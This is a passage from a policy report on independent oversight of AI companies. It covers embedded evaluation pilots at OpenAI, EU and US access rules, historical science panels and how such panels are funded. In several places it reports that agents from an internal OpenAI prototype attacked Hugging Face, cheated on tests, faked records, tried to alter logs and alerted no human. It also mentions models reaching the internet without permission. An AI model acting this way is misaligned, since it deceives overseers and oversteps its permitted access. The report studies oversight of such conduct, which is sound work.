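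| Assessment | Time and people | What the company controls | What assessors can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | One-month assessment window | Release of its non-public information; silent exit | The terms, and whether important material is missing |
| Hugging Face investigation | Three people, six days on site | Dates covered; redaction of non-public information | The general scope and terms, and whether important material is missing |
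| Apollo's pilot | Six people, four months | Access; use of what employees say | The conditions, and how redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce's pilot | Six weeks | Choice of staff; access; results on internal-only models | Every request for more access, and the answer |

The assessors' right to publish the limits of their work improves on the 2025 arrangements, when OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its system cards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions weaken its conclusions. OpenAI can still refuse requests for extra access, but Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the results.

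Other terms of Transluce's agreement are more restrictive. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about such models. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access. An internal prototype drove the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal prototype, it would report this to the committee but could not publish it.

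### Complaints about the pilots

Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI had run them voluntarily and chosen credible partners, but he concluded that they did not fulfil Altman's promise.

Many of the objections concern conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to staff, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx values such conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots",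 and the academics at Facebook lacked that help.

Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumors and mistaken recollections. It also lets OpenAI learn, before publication, what its staff have told the assessors.

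OpenAI has dismissed researchers accused of sharing information with METR. Companies have a legitimate interest in preventing leaks, since rivals would pay a great deal for their training methods. But employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an assessor may say less, even when the rules allow them to talk.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, described their access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for judging the company's safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It has agreed with Transluce that a fuller assessment, with broader access, should follow in early 2027.

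According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), by early December Apollo was also complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers also doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive result.

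Apollo made this complaint with months of the pilot left, which suggests that the right to discuss its conditions has some practical value. The academics at Facebook had to wait until 2023 for Wagner's account of their project, which began in 2020. But Apollo's only remedies are publicity and leaving. If it finishes with too little access, it can report that it could not answer its questions, but OpenAI can still tell the public that independent assessors spent four months inside the company.

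### Access by law

The European Union already gives researchers a right to some companies' data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the company has its European base, which for Meta is Ireland. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed who is funding the work and can keep the data safe. The research must concern the platform's risks to society or the measures against them, and the researcher must publish the results free of charge.

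If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to ask for a change, and only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The company must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept the change. The detailed rules also require companies to publish an overview of the data they hold, which partly solves the problem of outsiders not knowing what to ask for.

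Under these rules, a company can't choose its critics or withdraw halfway through because it dislikes the findings. But legal rights take time to establish. The Digital Services Act became law in 2022, and researchers could not apply for non-public data until October 2025. Companies also do not always comply. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which the same article covers. Data obtained through a court order or regulator can still contain errors like the one in Social Science One's data set, so researchers need a way to check it.

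Article 40 does not give anyone the right to examine an AI model before its release. The EU's AI Act comes closer, but it gives that power to officials. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is obeying the law or to investigate serious risks, and it can demand access to the source code. It can appoint independent experts to do this, including members of the Act's scientific panel, who can also alert the Commission to a risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

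A university team cannot apply for this access on its own initiative, and confidentiality rules limit what appointed experts can publish. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Commission might therefore be unable to examine a prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack, although embedded evaluators could see it.

The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act goes a little further. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. The company still chooses the evaluator and negotiates the contract, so the code would not give an independent panel a right to access the models.

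The United States has taken a voluntary approach. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. On 3 December, the White House announced that they must do both by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping its commitments under the Accord.

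The Accord's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check. Each company will also choose its own auditor, whereas under Article 40 the regulator decides which researchers qualify.

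## Do governments act on what independent panels report?

Governments often quote independent experts and sometimes take up a problem those experts raise, but they seldom turn an independent panel's findings directly into policy. When a subject matters enough to them, they tend to set up their own official panel. AI policy has followed a similar pattern so far. Outside assessors' results appear in official reports and in letters from members of Congress, but the clearest case of a government acting on an expert report involved one that California's governor had requested.

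### Citation, agenda-setting and adoption

*Policy uptake* is governments' use of an assessment. The weakest form is *citation*, when an official or legislator quotes a finding. A stronger form is *agenda-setting*, when governments hold hearings or open negotiations because an assessment has drawn their attention to a problem. The strongest is *adoption*, when governments write a finding or recommendation into a rule, a budget or the design of an institution.

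Citations are easy to count but can mislead, because politicians like to quote experts who support what they already want. Adoption of a panel's recommendations matters more but is harder to attribute to the panel. If a law had a 60% chance of passing without a report and a 75% chance with it, the report would have made a difference, but observers would see only whether the law passed. Researchers can better judge a report's influence by checking whether officials were working on the policy before the report came out, whether its proposals appear in the final text, and whether something else, such as a disaster, happened at the same time.

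*Information and Influence* (Mitchell, Clark and Cash, 2006) draws on a large comparison of global environmental assessments, some of which had considerable influence and others almost none. Assessments often changed who joined a debate and how they described the problem before they changed policy, if they changed it at all. Credibility, salience and legitimacy helped to explain the differences in influence. *Information as Influence*, an earlier paper from the same project by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, treats these as judgements that each audience makes for itself. In the 2006 book, Frank Biermann described how Indian experts and officials distrusted early global climate assessments in which few Indians had taken part, although Western governments relied on the same work.

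### The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases

The closest precedent for an independent AI panel is probably the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a small body of climate experts that governments bypassed within two years. In October 1985, scientists at a conference in Villach, Austria, agreed that temperatures would rise more in the first half of the 21st century than ever before in human history. The conference's three sponsors set up the group in July 1986, and each nominated two of its six members. The sponsors were two intergovernmental bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, and one non-governmental body, the International Council of Scientific Unions. No government chose the members or approved their work.

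According to Agrawala's *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (1997), the group's members had impeccable credentials. They included Syukuro Manabe, a pioneer of climate modelling, and the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, who recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". Another member, Gordon Goodman, eventually got money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, for two workshops in autumn 1987. Participants proposed that policymakers limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade.

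By then the United States was already promoting an alternative. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, wanted a climate treaty and had written to the US Secretary of State to urge action. American agencies disagreed about how to respond. The Department of Energy would not accept the Villach findings as grounds for a treaty because government officials had not prepared them. Its own climate assessment was also competing with the international one for some of the same scientists. The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and wanted to avoid expensive measures. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first.

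All of them could accept what they called an "intergovernmental mechanism". It gave officials a part in the assessment and put off any decision, but it also made an eventual treaty more feasible. The WMO's executive council backed the idea in mid-1987, and the IPCC first met in November 1988. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, thinks the United States probably also wanted more control over any discussion of climate policy. An American official chaired the IPCC's original working group on responses to climate change, and the United States reportedly used this position to show that there was no urgent need for further action.

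The workshops' call for drastic measures does not explain why governments replaced the group. The WMO's council acted a few months before the workshops took place, and American officials had been discussing the idea since 1986. Agrawala also blames the group's design. It had no specific mandate and did not have to report to its sponsors' governing bodies or to national governments. One observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

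A better-funded group with a clear audience might have lasted longer, but it would still have faced the Energy Department's objection, and it would have had little standing in countries that had no members in it. When a colleague doubted that another assessment was worth the effort, Bolin, who became the IPCC's first chairman, replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part.

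Government involvement in the IPCC helped produce the UN's 1992 climate convention. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated many government bureaucrats about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. But government involvement also led many people to regard the IPCC's summaries as political bargains, which at times damaged the summaries' credibility.

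Governments have acted on less official science. Scientists assessed the damage to the ozone layer much more informally in the early 1980s, and governments signed a convention to protect it in 1985. Agrawala argues that the evidence on climate change was by then at least as strong as the evidence on ozone. The difference was political, because a coalition of influential governments already wanted an ozone treaty, while no such coalition existed for climate change, and cutting greenhouse gases would affect entire economies. An independent panel on AI would face a situation closer to climate change, the harder of the two, because governments expect AI to affect their whole economies too.

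The Advisory Group may also have influenced governments years after it last met in 1990. That year the Stockholm Environment Institute published the group's technical work, including a report that suggested 2°C of warming as an upper limit beyond which the risk of grave damage would increase rapidly. The IPCC's first report overshadowed it, but European environment ministers adopted a 2°C limit in 1996, and nearly 200 governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below that level. The group deserves only part of the credit, since the economist William Nordhaus had used the same figure in the 1970s and German government advisers revived it in 1995.

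### Forerunners of official panels

Expert groups in other fields have also come before official panels, though after much longer intervals.

| Earlier expert work | Official panel | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (1986) | IPCC (1988) | 2 years |
| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment (main findings in 2005) | IPBES (2012) | 7 years |
| International Panel on Chemical Pollution (2008) | Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution (2025) | 17 years |
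| G20 experts' report on inequality (2025) | International Panel on Inequality | Proposed in 2025 |

More than 1,300 experts worked on the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment. It was not fully independent, because the UN sponsored it, but governments did not approve its text. The experts examined benefits that people get from nature, such as fresh water and fisheries, and found that people were degrading or unsustainably using about 60% of them. In 2006, evaluators reviewing the project for the UN found little sign that it had directly changed policy, especially in developing countries.

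The Millennium Assessment's effects became clearer later. In 2007 a committee of the British parliament recommended a similar study of the United Kingdom. The government supported one and drew on it for a 2011 policy paper on the natural environment. Governments also negotiated over a permanent panel at three meetings between 2008 and 2010, and founded IPBES in 2012. Its full name ends with "ecosystem services", the term that the Millennium Assessment had done most to popularise.

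Even so, the Millennium Assessment was only one source of IPBES. France's president, Jacques Chirac, called for an international body on biodiversity in January 2005, two months before the Assessment published its main findings. The two efforts later merged. Governments might have created some panel without the Assessment, though it would probably have focused less on what nature does for people.

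The global panel on chemicals and waste had an independent forerunner, the International Panel on Chemical Pollution, which academics founded. In 2019 the forerunner published an analysis of the gaps between scientists and the bodies that regulate chemicals. In February 2021 several of its members were among the scientists who argued in *Science* for a global panel. The UN Environment Assembly, in which all UN member states sit, decided in March 2022 to create one, and governments established it in Uruguay in June 2025.

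The Assembly had already asked in 2019 for a study of ways to strengthen the link between science and policy on chemicals, so the sequence is weaker evidence of the academics' influence than it looks. Their argument was well timed, because governments had begun to consider the question. They also argued for a body that they would not control, and evidently thought that governments would listen to an official panel more than to one of their own.

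Experts on inequality also called for an international panel, without first running one themselves for years. South Africa, which led the G20 group of large economies in 2025, asked a committee under the economist Joseph Stiglitz to report on global inequality. The committee's main recommendation that November was an international panel on inequality, modelled on the IPCC. The G20's leaders met in Johannesburg later that month but did not create one. Because a government commissioned the committee, this case is better evidence of what experts want than of what an independent panel can achieve.

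These examples probably make forerunners look more effective than they are. Anyone who looks for expert work that came before an official panel will nearly always find some, but will miss the groups whose work never led to one. An AI panel would also come too late to be quite the same kind of forerunner, because governments already back two international reports on AI. It could still try out work that neither report includes, such as investigating an accident or examining a company from inside, and governments might later make that work official.

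### The International Panel on Social Progress

About 300 social scientists contributed to the International Panel on Social Progress, but it is hard to identify a law, treaty or official body that resulted from its 2018 report.

The panel's lack of government backing does not by itself explain why the social scientists had so little visible effect. The Global Energy Assessment was of similar size, and governments did not approve its text either, yet its work reached the UN. Its director, Nebojsa Nakicenovic, also advised the UN Secretary-General on energy. In 2011 the UN launched an initiative with 2030 targets for access to modern energy, efficiency and renewable sources. These targets resembled goals in the assessment.

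A better explanation is that the panel had no definite audience. It addressed citizens and social movements as well as politicians, and no government was waiting for its answer to a particular question. An energy minister could use a calculation of what universal access to electricity would require, but no minister is responsible for social progress. Many of the panel's subjects also involve disagreements about values that experts have no special authority to settle.

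The panel may also have had influence that is hard to trace. Its ideas could have reached officials through teaching or through its authors' other work, and social scientists rarely get credit when a government changes how it thinks about a problem. But slow, invisible influence would not be enough for a panel on AI risk, which needs to influence particular decisions within a few years.

### Outside work in AI policy

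Non-governmental assessors already supply some of the main evidence in official reports on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* bases its figures for coding agents on METR's time horizons, and the UN panel's preliminary report used a similar estimate. Assessors' staff also help write and review official reports. Bengio and colleagues list Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and Anson Ho of Epoch AI in the writing group, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, among the informal reviewers. About 30 civil society organisations also commented on the draft.

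This uptake consists only of citations, made by scientists whom governments support rather than by ministers. The citations do give the results a wider audience. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN described its panel's preliminary report as a "common scientific starting point" for the Geneva meeting of governments. But both official reports must avoid recommending policies, so governments receive METR's numbers without any advice on how to respond.

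METR has influenced policy more through a proposal than through its measurements. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the idea that companies should specify in advance which safeguards a model's dangerous abilities would require. Anthropic, which had taken advice from METR, published the first such policy that month. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to write their own. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. The European Union and California made the practice a formal obligation that year.

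The proposal was adopted, but it did not come from an assessment of evidence, and it succeeded partly because companies liked it. They could write their own thresholds, and officials could then require something the leading companies already did. An independent panel could not expect the same cooperation for a recommendation that would slow the companies down.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a less clear case. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and around 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. Several provisions match what outside evaluators had wanted, including the commitment to have outsiders evaluate the riskiest models, but no single independent report accounts for the code. The European Commission also chose the experts and decided whether their text was adequate, so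 their influence came from an official appointment.

### Congress and the Hugging Face investigation

Congress's reaction to the attack on Hugging Face lets us compare what lawmakers wanted before and after an independent report. OpenAI admitted its agents' part in the attack on 21 July 2026, and METR published the outside investigation on 26 August.

The attack itself prompted lawmakers to act, without waiting for an independent panel's report. On 10 August, members of the House of Representatives called for hearings, a full investigation and federal safeguards in a letter released by Rep. Casar's office. Two other representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had already responded to the summer's incidents with a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that publishes an AI policy newsletter, the bill would require developers to keep the technical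 ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems.

The investigation helped lawmakers ask better questions. On 2 September Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the reports had shown the attack to be far larger than OpenAI's first disclosures suggested. He repeated the findings that agents had faked records and tried to alter logs, and that none had alerted a human. The investigators could not establish whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, so Casar asked OpenAI how often its models had reached the internet without permission.

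Lawmakers cited the investigation's narrow scope as a reason for further scrutiny. Casar objected that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for releasing the logs. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened his own investigation and accused OpenAI of giving the outside investigators too little information. On 9 September the Democratic senator Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, and argued that the case showed the need for mandatory independent audits. Assessors who have to accept limits on an investigation can therefore help make the case for stronger powers by publishing those limits.

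The letters also show why citation is weak evidence of influence. Blumenthal wrote that his own Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require the audits, but he and Hawley had introduced that bill in September 2025, almost a year before the attack. The investigation gave him a new argument for a position he already held. He also wrote, citing The New York Times's account of the report, that OpenAI had allowed data on only a single week, but METR gives a period more than twice as long.

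On 30 September Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. Hawley said Altman had declined to appear, but two outside assessors testified (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president, Chris Painter, described how the agents had cheated on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. When a senator asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen this in an OpenAI model the year before.

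Few independent panels get such direct access to legislators within five weeks of publishing. But the senators mainly disagreed about China, which the investigation did not cover. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that stricter American rules would let China get ahead. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet as tightly as China's does would let AI agents run out of control. More evidence about OpenAI's agents could not have resolved this disagreement. To affect the decision, a panel would also have had to assess Chinese policy.

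No law followed that autumn. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the day before the hearing. On 1 October, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican had blocked Democratic senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill.

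The day before the hearing, the White House obtained an accord in which six companies promised to hire outside auditors. Outside assessors had asked for something similar, but the timing alone cannot show that their work led to the promise. The attack, pressure from Congress and an Anthropic researcher's widely read public resignation all came in the preceding weeks. The promise is also much weaker than Blumenthal's proposal. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies' commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

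### Reports that governments asked for

Official backing does not guarantee that governments will act either. Governments have approved the summaries of six full IPCC assessments, yet annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since the first one in 1990. Emissions might have risen further without the IPCC, but governments have not done what the summaries they approved imply is necessary to meet their goals.

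Legislatures sometimes fail to act even on their own members' recommendations. In 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer. Congress has done little to follow up, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). If even a report organised by the Senate's majority leader had so little effect, the lack of a law after METR's investigation does not show that an official investigation would have done better.

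In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice on what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, and Rishi Bommasani was one of the main writers. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June, favouring more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents and assessment by third parties.

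State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, then revised a new one, SB 53, to follow the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The largest developers must now publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents to the state. Wiener added these duties after the experts had recommended greater transparency and incident reporting, so their influence here is unusually clear. The law's whistleblower protections did not originate with the experts, since Wiener's bill already included them before the draft report appeared.

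An independent panel could not count on the conditions this government commission had. Newsom had rejected one bill and needed advice that would let him sign another, and Wiener had a bill ready to amend, so both could act on the experts' report within months. Even then, the politicians did not adopt all of it. A version of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 would have required annual independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement before the final vote, and the law requires the largest developers only to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators.

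## How long do independent panels last?

An independent panel can last twenty years on modest grants or lose most of its staff within a few months. The long-lived panels have had a university host, and usually an endowment or a publication that readers expect at a set time. Government backing has not been a reliable alternative lately. In 2026 the United States withdrew from the IPCC, the IPCC nearly lost the right to spend its own money, and the US government's AI testing centre stopped publishing its research.

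### One report, renewable grants or an endowment

Some groups write a single assessment and then dissolve. They can't be closed down afterwards and never have to raise money again, but nobody is responsible for updating their findings. For example, readers of the Global Energy Assessment have to look elsewhere to learn which of its paths for the world's energy system are still open.

Most standing panels depend on grants that last a few years, and even a well-regarded panel may not get its grant renewed. A panel on three-year grants needs four renewals to last fifteen years. If it has an 80% chance of getting each one, its chance of getting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. An endowment removes this risk, but among these bodies only AI100 has one.

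| Body | Source of money | Working life | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment | UN agencies and other donors | 2001 to 2005 | Finished |
| Global Energy Assessment | Research institute and sponsors | 2006 to 2012 | Finished |
| International Panel on Social Progress | Grants and universities | 2014 to 2018 (first report) | No fixed date for another full report |
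| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases | Small grants | 1986 to 1990 | Replaced by the IPCC |
| International Panel on Fissile Materials | Renewable grants | Since 2006 | Active |
| Lancet Countdown | Renewable grants | Since 2016 | Active, with a yearly report |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Renewable grants | Since 2019 | Lost most of its staff by mid-2024 |
| Independent SAGE | Volunteers and crowdfunding | 2020 to 2023 | Dormant |
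| International Panel on the Information Environment | Renewable grants | Since 2023 | Active |
| METR | Donations | Since 2023 | Active |
| AI100 | Endowment | Since 2014 | Active; third report in November 2026 |

The table probably overstates how long independent panels last, because groups that fold early seldom leave enough of a trace to be noticed. Two of the active bodies are also only about three years old.

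### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) began in January 2006 with money from the MacArthur Foundation. Physics Today's *A disarmament agenda* put the panel's funding at about $500,000 a year, from MacArthur and another foundation, the Carnegie Corporation. That is a tenth of what METR said it could use in 2026 for one of its three lines of work.

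MacArthur gave roughly $100 million to nuclear work between 2015 and 2020. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a final three-year round of funding of about $30 million. It explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that it "did not see a line of sight" to its strategy's ambitious goals in the time it had set. MacArthur was judging whether the world was likely to reduce its nuclear dangers soon enough, so a group could have lost its grant however good its research was.

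*Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), the MacArthur Foundation's own review, describes the effects of ending its nuclear programme. MacArthur had been the largest foundation left in the field, and it ended the programme earlier than it had first planned. It gave ten of the field's main organisations $12.8 million of flexible support to help them adjust. Nearly half found some replacement money during that time, but most still worried about keeping up their work. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly because of limited funding. The evaluators relied mainly on interviews, about half of them with grantees, who had reason to stress how much they needed the money. But the grantees had been worried from the start. In *‘A big blow’* (2021), Tierney wrote to supporters of the Center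 for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation "with considerable urgency" after more than two decades of working with MacArthur.

Toma (2022) estimated that the exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year, even after counting new donors. In April 2025 a group of funders led by Carnegie committed $10.2 million over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is $5.1 million a year, which closely matches the estimated gap. But the money came more than a year after the gap was due to open, and some of it may be money these donors would have given anyway. Each donor also keeps control of its own grants, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*, so an applicant may still have to satisfy several of them.

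IPFM survived MacArthur's exit. In May 2026 its members spoke at an event that Austria, Brazil and Japan sponsored, and in June it published its yearly estimate of the world's stocks. In November Zhang reported on its website that China had probably begun trial operation of a second breeder reactor at Xiapu. IPFM's *Archive* lists main reports for 2010, 2011, 2013 and 2015. They had become less frequent well before MacArthur left, so its exit can't explain that change, although it may have made large new reports harder to fund.

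The panel probably survived the loss of a main donor because of Princeton University, whose Program on Science and Global Security runs its secretariat. Carnegie gave that programme a 30-month grant in December 2021, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Princeton University* (2021). Many of the panel's members also have jobs at other institutions, whereas a panel that paid all its own researchers would have had to dismiss some of them when the donor left.

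### The Stanford Internet Observatory

A university host did much less for the Stanford Internet Observatory, a small research group that studied the abuse of social media. The group ran well-known partnerships that tracked online rumours about American elections and COVID-19, and House Republicans attacked this work. *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a Washington Post article reporting that the group faced two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries by June 2024.

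The Stanford Internet Observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, left in November 2023. Its research director, Renée DiResta, left in June 2024 after Stanford did not renew her contract. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that another contract had expired, that others in the eight-person team had been told to look for work elsewhere, and that the group would do no more research on elections. Jackson's *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (2024) recounts that Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote, "Free speech wins again!"

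Stanford disputed this account in a statement on the Stanford Internet Observatory's website, denying that it had shut down or dismantled the group "as a result of outside pressure". It said the founding grants would soon run out and the group was looking for more money. Work on child safety would continue under a new faculty leader, and the group's journal and annual conference would also continue. Stanford also said staff would keep studying misinformation around the 2024 election, which is hard to reconcile with Platformer's report.

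The two explanations may overlap. Lawsuits and subpoenas take up researchers' time and require lawyers, so a donor considering a new grant could expect less research for the same money. In the same statement, Stanford said it was "deeply concerned" about lawsuits and investigations that discourage academic research. But it did not name a donor who had refused to renew for this reason, and the grants might have run out anyway.

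AI100 belongs to the same university and came through this period unharmed. It has its own endowment, and its broad reports give politicians little reason to issue subpoenas. A panel that accused a particular AI company of hiding a danger, or a government of ignoring one, would be in a position closer to the Observatory's. It could not budget for its legal costs, because they would depend on how angry its critics were and how much money they had.

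### Independent SAGE stops

Independent SAGE, the self-appointed group of scientists who advised the British public on COVID-19, did not depend on a large donor and had little trouble raising money. Its members worked without pay. Crowdfunding helped cover the cost of its broadcasts, and the group says both of its appeals reached their targets within days.

Independent SAGE held its last briefing on 4 December 2023. By then it had produced 62 reports and 139 live briefings in a little over three and a half years. It has never formally disbanded and says it could restart if circumstances changed, but it gives no reason for stopping. The World Health Organization had declared the emergency over that May, and fatigue may also have contributed. Of the 12 people the group lists as joining in May 2020, six had left by the end of 2022, including the founder, David King.

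The government stood down SAGE, its official advisory group, in February 2022, while the group's independent rival kept meeting, according to Research Professional News' *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies has not been activated since Covid*. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the number of meetings had taken a toll on SAGE's academics, who were also volunteers.

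Stopping was a reasonable choice for a group whose question had become less urgent. The risks of advanced AI are unlikely to fade in the same way, but public attention to them could. Volunteers might work every week in the months after a serious incident but find it much harder to keep going through two quiet years before the next one.

### What has kept others going

AI100's founders allowed for fatigue by appointing a new panel for each report, so no member has to serve more than once. The endowment has to pay for only one report every five years. All three panels, each under a different chair, delivered on schedule. This arrangement is durable partly because it requires little from panel members or the endowment, but it would not support the yearly or six-monthly reports that AI needs.

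The Lancet Countdown has published a report every year since 2017. Its unpaid academics get a publication in a leading medical journal, which their universities recognise, and the journal and the UN climate conference provide a deadline. Repeating the same indicators also keeps the work manageable. But the central staff still have to be paid, and the Countdown has relied heavily on one charitable foundation, Wellcome, so it could face the same problem IPFM faced when it lost MacArthur's funding.

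### Official bodies are not safe either

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 international bodies and treaties, including the IPCC, IPBES (its counterpart for nature) and the UN's climate treaty. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directed departments to stop taking part in them or supporting them.

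The IPCC kept going after it lost its richest member, but a dispute among the remaining members came closer to stopping it. They disagreed over the timetable for the next reports, and the dispute spread to the budget because some countries objected to spending plans that they thought favoured one schedule over another. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat is not allowed to use even the money it already has. In December, members agreed on only part of the 2027 budget, according to Carbon Brief. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called the agreement a "severe compromise".

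The rescue took place online, although more than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to. Daniela Schmidt, a former IPCC author, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports some countries have delayed approving the IPCC budget* that it might be time to give up unanimity and name the countries that block agreement. An independent panel with financial reserves could have continued its work.

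The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in 2023 to test advanced models and develop safety standards. The institute survived the change of administration, but in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its work towards national security and support for American industry. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026).

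By November the US centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre still exists and may be doing useful work for officials, but outside scientists can no longer build on that work.

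The future of the *International AI Safety Report* is also uncertain. The UK's commitment to run its secretariat is only temporary, and governments may eventually ask why they need both this report and the UN panel's, especially as Yoshua Bengio helps to lead both. The UN panel looks more secure for now because its members have terms until 2029. But its scope is so broad that merging the two could leave less room for catastrophic risk. Bengio is the only chair the safety report has had, so nobody knows how well it would do under another.

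### The cost of an interruption

A panel that closes leaves its old reports behind, but it may ruin a series of measurements. Suppose a panel measures how fast AI capabilities are growing by testing the best model once a year. Each result, on a logarithmic scale, has a random error with standard deviation *σ*. If the panel fits a straight line to results from the years *t*ᵢ, whose average is *t̄*, the standard error of the yearly growth rate is

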